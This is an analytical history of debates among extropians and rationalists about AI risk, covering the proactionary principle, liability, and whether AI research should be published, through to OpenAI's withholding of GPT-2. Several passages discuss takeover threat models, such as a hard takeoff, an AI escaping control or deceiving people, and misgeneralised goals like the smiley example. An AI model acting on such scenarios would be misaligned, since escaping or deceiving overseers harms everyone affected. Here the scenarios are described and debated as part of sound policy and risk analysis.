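On 7 May, More published the Extropy Institute's formal answer to Bill Joy, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (Extropy Institute, 2000), on its website. On 18 May, he sent the media and the list a press release about it, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (More, 2000), naming Kurzweil among those who joined him in the rebuttal. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* argues that relinquishment would not work and that it was "ethically appalling". More mentioned a third charge, that relinquishment would lead to authoritarian control and still fail, but left it for another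 essay. His case therefore rests mostly on consequences, and a reader with no libertarian sympathies could accept it.

More accepted that the technologies could be dangerous. He thought genetic engineering was a minor risk, but wrote that runaway superintelligence had received less attention than nanotechnology and that extropians had to keep addressing it. He accepted what Kurzweil called fine-grained relinquishment, in which developers voluntarily avoid the riskiest designs. For example, Drexler had recommended nanomachines that stop working unless someone supplies an uncommon ingredient. More's main answer to superhuman AI was that people should gradually merge with it, so that there would be no separate "them" to fear.

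He first argued that a ban would give power to those who ignored it, because careful developers would obey while people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition" carried on. He concluded that open societies should develop these technologies faster so that they would have the best defences.

The 1972 convention on biological weapons, Joy's own example, partly supports More's argument, because the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret programme in breach of it. But the United States was not left helpless, because it kept other weapons and continued research on vaccines and detection. A country can give up a weapon and still study how to defend against it. More's argument also assumes that whoever builds a technology can control it, which is reasonable for a weapon. But if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, having a careful developer build it first protects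 no one, as Yudkowsky concluded after 2002. The argument is therefore stronger against bans meant to prevent misuse than against bans meant to prevent accidents.

More's second argument was that delay causes deaths. He described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" that people ignore because it has always been with them, and he said that halting these technologies would condemn billions to diseases that medicine could cure. Slow approval has done harm in some cases. *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the example of the RTS,S malaria vaccine, which spent 23 years in clinical trials. The World Health Organization's precautions accounted for six of those years, even though other regulators had already approved the vaccine.

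About 100,000 people die every day from causes linked to ageing, or 36.5 million a year, which is just under 0.5% of the eight billion people now alive. An assumption generous to More is that the technology in question would end all those deaths at once. Even then, a year's delay would save more of the people now living than it let die if it cut the risk of everyone dying by more than about half a percentage point. If a ban removed the whole of Leslie's 30% risk, the lives saved would match the deaths from roughly 65 years of delay. Joy's relinquishment had no end date, so the deaths from delay would eventually outnumber the lives saved, however large the risk it removed. A ban would also have to work to save anyone, and More thought it had practically no chance of working.

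He added that he would object even if relinquishment did improve the odds of survival, because he found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate". That objection rests on a value that many of the people who would bear the risk do not share. The idea that safety measures can themselves be deadly has lasted. In a 2026 debate with Yudkowsky, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival*, other participants emphasised the existential risk of not building AI.

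More's third argument was that nobody could enforce a global ban. He wrote that six billion people "do not and will not agree" to give up technologies that offer them wealth, medicine and military strength, and that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons even though these are fairly easy to detect. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons eight decades after the first test, partly because of treaties and inspections. Such partial success helps a great deal if each additional owner adds a little risk, but much less if a single release could kill everyone, as Joy feared.

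Enforcement also depends on what a technology requires. Joy thought his three technologies needed only knowledge, but the most powerful AI systems of the 2020s need great numbers of specialised chips in large data centres, which inspectors can find more easily than a laboratory in a garage. Cannon (2023), in *AI Apocalypse*, doubts that this will prevent secret projects for long, because hardware is getting cheaper and software more efficient. If he is right, limits on large data centres could delay dangerous AI but would become harder to enforce every year.

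### The proactionary principle

More next worked on a general rule for such cases. In 2004 the Extropy Institute held the Vital Progress Summit, where participants criticised the precautionary principle. Under that principle, an innovation should wait until there is good evidence that it is safe. More drew on their discussions to propose an alternative in *The Proactionary Principle*. It starts from the claim that people's freedom to innovate is valuable to humanity, so anyone who wants to restrict an innovation bears the burden of proof.

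Under the rest of the principle, decision-makers weighing a proposed restriction should judge risks by the available science, not popular fears, and treat natural dangers on the same basis as technological ones. They should count the benefits lost by giving up a technology and the risks of any substitute. They should deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones, and give less weight to harms that people could adapt to. A restriction deserves consideration only if the possible harm is both severe and significantly probable, and it should be no heavier than the harm warrants.

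The precautionary principle has many versions. More concentrated on a statement drawn up at the Wingspread conference in Wisconsin in 1998, under which people should take precautions against a threat to health or the environment even before science has fully established cause and effect, and the proponent of the activity has to prove its case. He also quoted a stricter formula that would permit no new technology without scientific proof that it will cause no harm. No technology could meet that standard, and More was right that it would have prevented electricity and X-rays, but he also condemned every other version as biased against progress. That criticism is hard to apply to the much milder Rio Declaration of 1992, which concerns only serious or irreversible damage and states that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing *cost-effective* measures.

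The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a company wants to train an AI system, experts disagree about whether it could escape human control, and no experiment can settle the question beforehand. Under the Wingspread rule the company waits, while under More's rule it goes ahead. The choice of rule therefore determines who bears the consequences of not knowing whether the system is dangerous.

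Holbrook and Briggle (2013) argue in *Knowing and acting* that how much knowledge people demand before anyone acts is likely to depend on their position. Companies that pollute water, for example, gain from acting early and do not bear the full burden of contamination. More's rule requires the people exposed to a harm to provide the evidence, though they often have less information than the company. His defenders reply that the opposite rule causes hidden losses too. An economist writing for Econlib (2007) praised More for counting "the progress you don't see because you didn't allow change".

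The principle gives no clear answer on human extinction. A threat of extinction can never be "known and proven" before it happens, and More ranked immediate threats above distant ones and more certain threats above less certain ones. But he also ranked irreversible harms above temporary ones, and nobody can adapt to extinction. These criteria conflict for AI, and he did not say how to weigh them or how large a probability counts as significant.

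Max More kept revising his Proactionary Principle. The July version of *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) had nine components, including a trigger for reviewing each decision later. In November, More (2005) sent the mailing list a version with ten. Under the new component, decision-makers should respect people's different values and, where feasible, let them make their own trade-offs. It is not feasible for people to make their own trade-offs about a technology that endangers everybody at once.

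### More and Wood on AI in 2023

In 2023 More applied these ideas to AI in two essays. He wrote the first in response to an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause. According to Cannon's summary, More called the pause "a terrible idea" and gave reasons much like those of 2000. He argued that China and Russia would be unlikely to comply and that delay would hold back medicine and life extension. He also warned of a "hardware overhang", in which computing power accumulates during a pause and AI then advances faster. He supported some precautions. He opposed connecting powerful AI to potentially dangerous systems, preferred special-purpose AI to general AI, and favoured reasonable transparency, though he wanted companies to keep enough secret to stop bad actors from catching up.

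The second essay was called "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity". David Wood, a futurist who had written a book on managing such dangers, replied on his blog in June. In *The rise of AI*, Wood (2023) objected that More presented only two options, stopping AI or hurrying to obtain its benefits, and left out careful development. He also wanted to distinguish harm from ruin. He wrote that it makes sense to allow local failures and learn from them, but that a society cannot learn from a failure that destroys it.

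More answered in the comments three days later. He denied wanting AI as fast as possible, and said that if he did, he would have asked for AI companies to be exempt from liability. Instead, he had called for courts to hold the makers and users of AI accountable under existing law, backed by product recalls, contracts and insurance. He opposed a central "Department of AI".

More's reason was the incentives of regulators. He cited the economist Gordon Tullock, who studied how officials and interest groups use government for their own ends. He also gave the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a classic example of harmful regulation. An official who approves a product that kills people is likely to be blamed, while one who blocks a product that would have saved lives usually escapes notice, so agencies have reason to be too cautious. More also mentioned regulatory capture, in which regulation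 comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. This may make an agency too lenient towards big companies or too hard on their smaller rivals.

Such incentives are a good reason to design an agency carefully, but they do not prove More's claim that the agency model is "practically always" harmful. Air travel, for example, became far safer and far more common under close supervision. Companies have incentives too, since their owners collect the profits from a risky product while other people bear part of the risk. Wood had asked for a study of where regulation had worked and where it had gone wrong, and More said he did not object to one.

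### Multiplying and adding risks

Wood also objected to More's arithmetic. More had quoted eight conditions that must all hold for AI to cause a catastrophe, and multiplied their probabilities to reach a very small number. The AI must have real intelligence, pursue its own goals, be able to act in the world, escape control, have no rivals of its own kind, have an alien morality, improve itself and deceive people. More took the method from the writer Rohit Krishnan, who imitated the astronomer Frank Drake's equation for the number of civilisations in the galaxy in *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*. Krishnan also included a ninth condition, that the AI develops fast, which is not in the list Wood quotes from More.

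If eight independent conditions each have a 50% chance, the chance that all of them hold is 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. Conditions are independent if learning that one holds doesn't change the odds of the others. Independence is hard to believe here, because a very intelligent AI is also more likely to be able to deceive people and improve itself. Krishnan assumed it, but admitted that at the extremes "all correlations go to 1". This didn't worry him much, because people who estimate each factor with the others in mind will adjust their numbers.

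But anyone who does so is estimating the chance of each step *given that the earlier steps have happened*, which may be much higher. Eight steps at 80% each give 0.8⁸, or 17%, about forty times the first result. Multiplication is correct in both cases. The mistake, often called the multiple-stage fallacy, is to multiply figures that ignore the earlier steps, which makes almost any event look unlikely if it is divided into enough stages.

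Both calculations also assume that a disaster needs every condition on the list. If several rival AIs could do as much damage as one, the uniqueness condition is unnecessary. When Krishnan wrote, ChatGPT only responded to what people typed. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out tasks, so his conditions about pursuing goals and acting in the world look much closer to being met. If six conditions remain, each with a 50% chance, the probability of disaster is 1.6%. Even 0.4% is not reassuring, because a 0.4% chance of everyone dying amounts to an expected loss of more than 30 million lives. Krishnan initially thought the safety concerns were silly, but listing the variables made him "vastly more sympathetic" to the people who held them.

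Wood argued that the risks should be added, because AI could lead to catastrophe through design flaws, hacking, unforeseen surroundings or clashes with other AIs. If there are four independent routes to disaster, each with a 5% chance, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.95⁴, or 81%, which leaves a 19% chance of disaster. Simple addition gives 20% because it counts cases where two or more routes occur together more than once. The 19% figure assumes that any one route is enough to cause disaster and that the routes don't share a cause. If all four can only occur together, as the result of a single failure, the total chance is still only 5%.

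Wood departed slightly from the first assumption. He wrote that a catastrophe would come from adverse developments in "two or more" of the factors on his slide. If a disaster required at least two of four independent developments, each with a 5% chance, its probability would be 1.4%, close to the figures he was criticising. The methods can be combined by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in each route, then adding up the results for all the routes. People need to agree on how many routes there are and which steps each one requires.

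More conceded part of this, telling Wood that he had been "uneasy about the multiplicative approach" and had ended up listing obstacles to disaster in the essay without multiplying them. He thought adding made a lot of sense for the whole range of AI risks, but still believed his approach was mostly appropriate for the specific scenario of AI doom. That defence works only if there is essentially one way for AI to kill everyone.

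### Liability when nobody is left to sue

More had preferred liability to prohibition since 2004, when he wrote that the common law holds people responsible for injuries they cause in proportion to the foreseeable risk. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it, and no official has to decide in advance what it may build. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* illustrates the idea with a steam railway that throws sparks beside a farmer's field. Unlike a ban, liability lets the railway keep running if the trains are worth more than the damage. This works because the farmer survives to make a claim and the railway can afford to pay it.

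Existing law may be less ready for AI than More assumed. A victim who alleges negligence has to show that the company owed a duty of care, breached it, and caused an injury by doing so. Noema points out that courts judge care narrowly. When a driver of a large car hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger to others. By the same reasoning, a developer that took ordinary care would not have to justify building a dangerous system.

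Product liability covers defects in the product itself, but usually only after a company has released it, so it might not cover an accident during training. Courts are also unsure whether AI models count as products. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* proposed model legislation to bring the leading AI companies under state product liability law. The institute had also published the pause letter, which called for liability for harm caused by AI, so More and the people he was arguing against agreed on this remedy.

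The size of the harm is a more basic difficulty. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected liability is at most $500 million, or 0.5% of the expected damage. If the accident kills everyone, the company's liability is zero, because no one would be left to sue it. Its managers would die too, which gives them some reason to be careful, but they have that reason with or without liability law.

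Liability can still reduce the chance of such an accident if smaller failures with the same causes come first. A developer that has to pay each time its system deceives a customer or damages a network will try to correct the fault before the system becomes more powerful. Developers would have time to do this if AI improved gradually, as Hanson expected, but might not if it leapt ahead as suddenly as Yudkowsky expected.

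Insurance, one of More's remedies, extends the range somewhat. Tian, in *Selected Essays*, proposes capping liability at what the world's reinsurers (the companies that insure insurers) could absorb. Only developers that accept outside evaluations and other safety requirements beforehand would get the cap. Insurers could demand such checks in private contracts, without the central department that More opposed. But an insurer also cannot lose more than its capital, and it has no financial reason to charge more for the risk that an accident might leave nobody to make a claim.

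## Should research on powerful AI be published? The dispute before 2015

Courts and insurers can judge an AI project only if they know what its builders are doing, and members of the extropian list disagreed about how much builders should reveal. The question came up on 19 April 2001, when *Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh, 2001) introduced Wired's readers to Yudkowsky's "undeniably unusual pursuit". Eugene Leitl forwarded the article to the list. He did not believe the project was real, and told Yudkowsky that nothing convinces people better than "a killer demo".

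### An open-source seed AI

Adrian Tymes agreed with Leitl, and complained that when he had offered to help write Flare, a programming language for Yudkowsky's planned seed AI, Yudkowsky had asked him to wait for the notes. Tymes told Yudkowsky that publishing everything, in enough detail for a stranger to build the system, was "a practical prerequisite to actually building what you propose". He argued that one person working alone would never finish, and that people who keep a design in their heads can fool themselves into thinking it is complete. He gave the example of a calculator for plasma engines that he had posted to the list. He noticed an error in it only after posting it, and as far as he knew no other reader ever found it. His example shows that writing for readers makes an author more careful, but it doesn't show that readers catch mistakes.

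Yudkowsky answered that the Singularity Institute had "one full-time guy", who was busy with Friendly AI. He did not mention danger. Tymes replied that Yudkowsky would keep working alone until he posted his working notes and let others take over. Another subscriber, Mitchell Porter, urged impatient volunteers to start coding parts of a seed AI themselves, and thought the more who did so, the better. Brian Atkins, replying for the institute, did not object and asked for comments on *Creating Friendly AI*.

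In July a subscriber called Reason asked why the institute did not use SourceForge, a website where volunteers develop open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read, use and change). Yudkowsky said he had once planned to, but had changed his mind after reading Eric S. Raymond, a programmer who wrote about how such projects succeed. Yudkowsky's objections were all about engineering, not safety. He said that volunteers do best when they copy something well understood, as Linux copied Unix, and that they need a program that already does something interesting. They also work loosely together, whereas AI would need a tightly knit team. Reason suggested that the institute design a framework and let volunteers fill in the components, but Yudkowsky doubted that the work would divide so neatly.

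Some extropians valued open source for political reasons. In August 1999, one of them worried on their mailing list that the military would control the first AI, and Robert Bradbury recommended open source as the way to avoid this. The cypherpunks had taken much the same approach to encryption.

By August 2003 people on the list were asking whether it was safe to publish research on powerful AI. Sandberg worked through the possibilities and concluded that the sensible policy depended on how hard a seed AI is to build and whom a developer trusts.

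| What a developer believes | What Sandberg expected the developer to do |
|---|---|
| A small group could build a seed AI, and it would almost certainly be safe | Spread the code so that AI arrives sooner |
| A small group could build one, and the developer trusts only himself to do it right | Work in secret and try to be first |
| A small group could build one, and it is too dangerous for anyone to try | Warn the public and accept police raids on developers |
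| Only a huge project could build one, and the developer trusts that project | Go public and hope to join it |
| Only a huge project could build one, and the developer distrusts it | Keep quiet |

Sandberg thought that if only a huge project could build powerful AI, spreading the code would matter little, except that knowledgeable readers could criticise it. He worried more about what would happen if policymakers came to share Yudkowsky's view that a small group might build something immensely powerful. He thought they would then treat AI research like homemade biological weapons, and wrote, "Expect marines kicking in doors." He also guessed that people who held Yudkowsky's view were already working quietly in cellars.

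### Hibbard's quarrel with the institute

Bill Hibbard, who wrote scientific software at the University of Wisconsin, wanted AI research to be both open and regulated by the government. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he attacked the institute for assuming that Congress would write unworkable rules and for trusting the brightest researchers to make AI Friendly. He predicted that the most powerful AIs would run on "$5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations" and would pursue those organisations' profits or military power unless the public forced them to do otherwise. His picture of who would build AI has held up better than Yudkowsky's picture of a private research team.

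Yudkowsky replied on SL4 that few people want to destroy the world on purpose. "The problem is people doing it by ..." he wrote. He thought anyone with the skill to give an AI a chosen set of values would also know how to choose them fairly. In his view, people without that skill were only fighting over who got to commit suicide. He feared that some of them, given enough computing power, might produce an AI by brute force without understanding it. Anyone who believes this has a strong reason to fear publication, because every published advance that makes AI easier to build allows more people to build it without understanding it.

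On 26 May 2003 Hibbard described three possible policies. Bill Joy wanted to prohibit AI, the institute and most SL4 members wanted to allow it without regulation, and Hibbard wanted to allow it with regulation. He added, "It is hard to imagine a safe singularity created in secret." Yudkowsky answered that there is "no divine right of democracy" and that Congress cannot understand how little it knows. If Hibbard described the list fairly, the people most afraid of AI in 2003 mostly opposed regulating it.

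Hibbard and Yudkowsky quarrelled again in 2006 over a technical proposal. In 2001 Hibbard had suggested giving machines a built-in reward for human happiness, which they would recognise from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky cited this in a book chapter as an example of failure, because such a machine might prefer tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces to happy people. Hibbard called the scenario inconsistent, arguing that a machine clever enough to rule the world could tell a smiley from a person. Yudkowsky replied that it could tell them apart but might still count both as good. If its training examples included smiling people as good cases and dogs, cats and boats as bad ones, a rule that accepts smileys would fit those examples as well as a rule that rejects them. Hibbard thought the machine could learn to classify things as most people do, and in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) accused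 Yudkowsky of confusing a general framework for learning with one particular algorithm.

Yudkowsky explained that many AI researchers had made similar mistakes, and that he had singled out Hibbard because Hibbard had published his. This is slight evidence in favour of publishing, since people can only criticise a design they have seen. However, Hibbard had already given up the built-in version by 2004, so he did not need Yudkowsky's criticism of that part. The quarrel did not last. Hibbard records in *The Reductionist Apocalypse* that the institute gave him a prize for the best safety paper at a 2012 conference and made him a research associate that December.

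In March 2008 Hibbard made his full case for openness in *Open Source AI*, a paper for a workshop on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can deal with as wide a range of problems as people can. His main concern was corruption. He regarded the builders of superhuman AI as humanity's agents, like elected officials, because their work will affect everyone, and he argued that people can check their agents only if they can see what those agents do. He also wanted as many people as possible to look for errors. Yudkowsky hoped to prove mathematically that an AI would keep its friendly intentions as it changed. Hibbard doubted that anyone could prove this about a machine in the physical world, and pointed out that mathematicians often find the mistakes in a proof only after publication. Lastly, he thought openness would reassure the public and make political cooperation easier.

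Hibbard compared AI with nuclear and biological weapons, whose details governments keep secret. He argued that a small elite has little to gain from using such weapons, because they only destroy, whereas an elite with a superhuman AI could use it to grow richer and more powerful and to stop anyone else from building one. By this argument, secrecy is more dangerous for AI than for weapons. He admitted that malicious or incompetent people might use open designs, but hoped that well-meaning people backed by democratic governments would outcompete them. He thought they would have time because progress would be gradual.

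### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

In 2008 the institute itself and Ben Goertzel's company provided the first funds for OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AGI project. Goertzel also held the title of Director of Research at the institute. The collaboration faded after a change of leadership, though he stayed on as an adviser. When he blogged about his work in 2010, followers of the institute filled the comments with hopes that OpenCog would fail. One wrote that anyone who went ahead without being completely sure it was safe was "committing the Holocaust".

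Goertzel answered in October with an essay that IEET, a transhumanist think tank, also published. He gave the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He had found no clear argument for it anywhere, so he assembled one from four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
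2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon lose all respect for them.
3. Once an AI is intelligent enough, it is fairly likely to improve itself so fast that people cannot stop it, which he called a hard takeoff.
4. A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably Friendly design will very probably produce an AI that does not respect people's right to exist.

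Goertzel agreed that the conclusion followed from the premises, but he did not accept all of them. He found the first reasonably plausible. He rejected the second because human values have changed throughout history and already take many forms, which suggested to him that they are robust. On the third, he thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after an AI had clearly reached the level of a very intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. On the fourth, he did not know how likely a good outcome was, and he expected researchers to find out by experimenting with early systems.

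He also doubted that anyone could provide the proof. The proof would depend on current physics, which scientists may revise, and on a precise definition of "safe", which nobody had. He thought any practical AGI would be partly unpredictable, because the only one of his designs that came close to provable safety needed far too much computing power.

Goertzel therefore proposed to build modest systems such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics and intelligence, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide together whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technologies. He wanted to do this "carefully and openly". He conceded that "nasty people" might misuse the early systems, which worried him more than a hard takeoff did.

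Goertzel's plan works only if people can survive early failures and learn from them about later systems. In a conversation recorded by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), the investor Jaan Tallinn compared the Singularity Institute's work to defusing a bomb, and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, wondered whether that whole framework was "completely off". Someone defusing a bomb cannot learn by trial and error, which is the method Goertzel's plan relies on. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky restated the institute's argument in his own words. He included the step in which an AI is too powerful for people to stop, which Goertzel's plan has to avoid.

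LessWrong members discussed the essay in a thread titled *Ben Goertzel: The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). One thought the danger was already visible because people cannot restrain political parties and companies that pursue the wrong goals, even though these organizations are less intelligent than an educated person. Goertzel had mentioned the hope that great intelligence brings empathy. Another member defended this hope, arguing that an AI would gain more from endless cooperation with people than from destroying them. Others asked how much empathy he felt for a bacterium.

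The debate then moved to comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything gains from trade, because nobody has time to do everything. Critics replied that the principle shows only that trading with people is better than ignoring them, and that a superintelligence could also take people apart and build something more useful from the material. This reply refutes the claim that trade must keep people safe, but it does not show how likely such an AI is, which was Goertzel's original question.

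In January 2012 Goertzel held a written debate with Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) agreed that AGI was likely within the century, could destroy humanity, and needed careful work, but they differed over how to reason about it. Muehlhauser trusted methods that approximate the laws of logic and probability. Goertzel answered that ordinary science had a long record of success, which this stricter programme lacked. He also felt that turning every molecule into a picture of Mickey Mouse would be a stupid goal, "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser replied that it was stupid only by human standards and that a very intelligent machine could have it, a point close to one Bostrom had made in 1998. That point does not settle whether theory or experiment is the better way for builders to find a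 good goal.

### The deleted post

In July 2010 a LessWrong member called Roko speculated that a future AI might have reason to punish people who had known it could exist but not helped create it. The idea distressed some readers. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it on the forum. He later said he had not thought Roko's argument was correct, but believed nobody should spread an idea that might harm people who learned it.

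Members protested against the ban for months. One defender argued that the usual objections to censorship apply to embarrassing facts about the censor, or to instructions, such as encryption code, that let people do what the censor dislikes. The defender said this post was neither, so moderators could simply ask whether it was true and whether an informed reader would want to see it. Opponents replied that people learn from working out why a false idea is false, and that the ban made research on Friendly AI look ridiculous. Other defenders said they could not explain their reasons without spreading the idea, so sceptics had to trust their judgment.

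An institute that keeps its AI research private asks for the same kind of trust. In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, a LessWrong member wrote that he could not tell the community's claims from consistent fiction, and asked for something he could check. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, later objected to an "elitist strain" in Yudkowsky's thinking, the idea that it might be best for a small group to develop AI in secret. He remembered people saying that Yudkowsky might be the only person alive who could solve the problem. Such critics thought the deletion and the secrecy both came from a belief that a few people could decide what was safe for others to know.

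Nobody could escape the consequences if a secret project built a superintelligence badly, whereas readers who disliked the ban could discuss the post on other websites. Their discussions made it far better known than it would otherwise have been.

### Do more readers make AI safer?

Secrecy makes claims hard to check. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO, a program that improved its own methods and reportedly won a war-game championship. Lenat never released the code, and according to *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a 2009 LessWrong post, his introductory paper leaves a programmer mystified about how the program worked. Outsiders could not tell how much Lenat himself had contributed to its success.

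Publishing code does not guarantee that anyone finds its flaws. In April 2014 researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in the open-source software that protected much of the web's traffic. The faulty code had been public for two years. Its maintainers released a fix the same day, so openness worked well once somebody noticed the flaw. It would work less well for an AI that did irreversible damage before anyone noticed its flaw.

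Outsiders can also find faults without seeing any code. *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016) cites Volkswagen, which used trade secrecy to hide software that cheated on emissions tests. But testers exposed the cheating by measuring exhaust on the road. Regulators could similarly test an AI's behaviour while its design stays private, if the company gives them access.

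The case against publication is that it could let a careless developer build a powerful AI before a careful one has finished testing it. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which appeared days after OpenAI announced its founding, describes a careful Dr. Good and a Dr. Amoral who skips the safety tests. Suppose Dr. Good has a working design and needs two years to test it, while Dr. Amoral would need three years to invent it himself. If Dr. Good keeps the design secret, the safe AI comes first by a year. If he publishes it and Dr. Amoral can build it in six months, the untested AI comes first by eighteen months. Publication would be the safer choice only if outside readers cut the testing from two years to less than six months.

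Secrecy helps Dr. Good only if his lead over Dr. Amoral is longer than the time he needs for testing. If Dr. Amoral were a year from inventing the design himself, he would finish first anyway, and Dr. Good would have given up outside criticism for nothing. The design could also leak. If 50 people know it and each has an independent 1% chance per year of revealing it, there is a 63% chance that at least one will do so within two years.

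Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. These do not all help Dr. Amoral equally. A developer can announce what its AI is for and how it tests for danger without giving a rival the means to build it. Bostrom expected greater openness to do mostly good in the short term, but found the long-term effects complex. Judging them depends partly on whether one cares most about people alive now, who gain if AI arrives sooner, or gives future generations equal weight. If future generations count equally, avoiding extinction matters far more than a few years' delay.

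Hibbard replied to the story of the two doctors that Dr. Amoral could not hide, because the first human-level AI would need computing resources that only a few institutions have, and governments could detect and stop secret projects if the public demanded it. He also asked how anyone would know that "Dr. Good" really was good. Like a ban, his answer works only while powerful AI needs large data centres. It also makes openness depend on a government with the power to shut projects down, a power Bradbury had hoped open source would get around.

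## How did secrecy at AI companies divide them?

Until 2015 the argument was mostly about machines that nobody knew how to build. On 11 December of that year Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that had large donors and promised to be open. Over the next eight years OpenAI gave up most of that openness and cited safety as one of its reasons. Many people who feared AI approved of the change. Others, including some who feared AI just as much, saw it as a few companies taking the technology for themselves.

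### The promise and the email

OpenAI (2015) wanted AI to extend the wills of individual people and to be, "in the spirit of liberty, as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It encouraged its researchers to publish their papers and code and promised to share any patents. Peter Thiel, an early funder of the Singularity Institute, was among the donors who together committed $1 billion.

OpenAI's founders worried most about one company getting too far ahead. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 message in which Altman told Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. When a journalist asked whether OpenAI's openness might give a villain powerful AI, Altman answered that most people are good and can contain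 the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop an occasional bad actor. Sandberg had put similar trust in countermeasures when he argued against the Sysop in 2001.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the best-known rationalist writers, replied within a week on his blog, Slate Star Codex. Besides the story of Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral, he imagined physicists who discover an atomic bomb that anyone can build from car parts, but which destroys a hemisphere if the builder makes a mistake. The physicists fear that one country might monopolise the bombs, so they post the instructions to every household. Alexander argued that Altman and Musk were asking who would use a superhuman AI when nobody yet knew how to make one that people could use safely. He also argued that if AI went from the level of a cow to far above human level within a month, there would be hardly any time for everybody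 to own one.

Alexander did not think the danger of monopoly justified the risk. Apple and Google had overtaken Microsoft when it looked unbeatable, and governments can break up a company that grows too strong. A company could escape competitors and governments only if its AI could defeat an army before anyone reacted, and in that case he thought publishing the research would be reckless. But this argument depends on the state restraining the company, and a libertarian would ask what happens if the state prefers to take over the AI. Alexander granted that openness made the most sense if progress was slow and AI was easy to control.

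His essay soon reached OpenAI. On 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sent it to Musk with a warning that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied the same day. Sutskever wrote that if a hard takeoff happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. He concluded that as AI came closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". The "Open" in the name, he explained, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still right in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" to Sutskever's email.

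OpenAI (2024) quoted the exchange in its defence after Musk sued the company, and Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reprints it in full from the court record. Sutskever wrote his email three weeks after OpenAI made an announcement with no hint that it would stop publishing, so anyone who had joined or praised OpenAI for its openness had reason to feel misled. But the email is also evidence against the theory that safety was only ever an excuse for profit, because OpenAI had nothing to sell at the time.

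In early 2017 OpenAI's founders realised that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing power, far more than donors would give, so they began to plan a company that could take investment. Musk wanted majority ownership and initial control of the board. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, objected to "a structure where you could become a dictator". The founders had set out to prevent a monopoly, but now they suspected one another of wanting one. Musk left in February 2018.

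Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that people both inside and outside the AI safety community disagreed about openness, and thought many people were "justifiably afraid" of leaving the creation of AGI to a few. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* raised the opposite worry, that by sharing its results OpenAI made it easier for new rivals to appear, some of whom might care less about safety.

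### GPT-2 and the price of a copy

OpenAI first withheld a model for safety reasons on 14 February 2019. It had trained the language model, GPT-2, to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web, and GPT-2 could continue a prompt for a page or more in passable English. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) came with a technical paper and a small version of the model, about 8% of the full size. OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset because it feared people would produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It called the decision an experiment and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped few would do so at first, which would leave time for discussion.

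In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop the methods behind models like GPT-2, estimated how much protection secrecy gave. He noted that GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, which OpenAI had trained in a month on eight graphics processors. Renting eighty processors for a month cost about $50,000, and trial and error might double the bill. Secrecy would therefore stop hobbyists and small organisations, but it would only briefly delay a foreign government that wanted to flood an election with propaganda. Howard valued the delay. He wanted AI researchers to follow the practice in software security, where people who find a flaw are expected to warn those affected before publishing the details. But he also thought that the public could defend itself better with access to the model, and he could not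 decide whether OpenAI should release it.

Many academics were less patient. Some were blunter than Howard's readers and accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. VentureBeat noted that other researchers could not fully verify the results. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had backed Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit over encryption code in the 1990s, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without supporting evidence, but left open whether the company was right to withhold the model.

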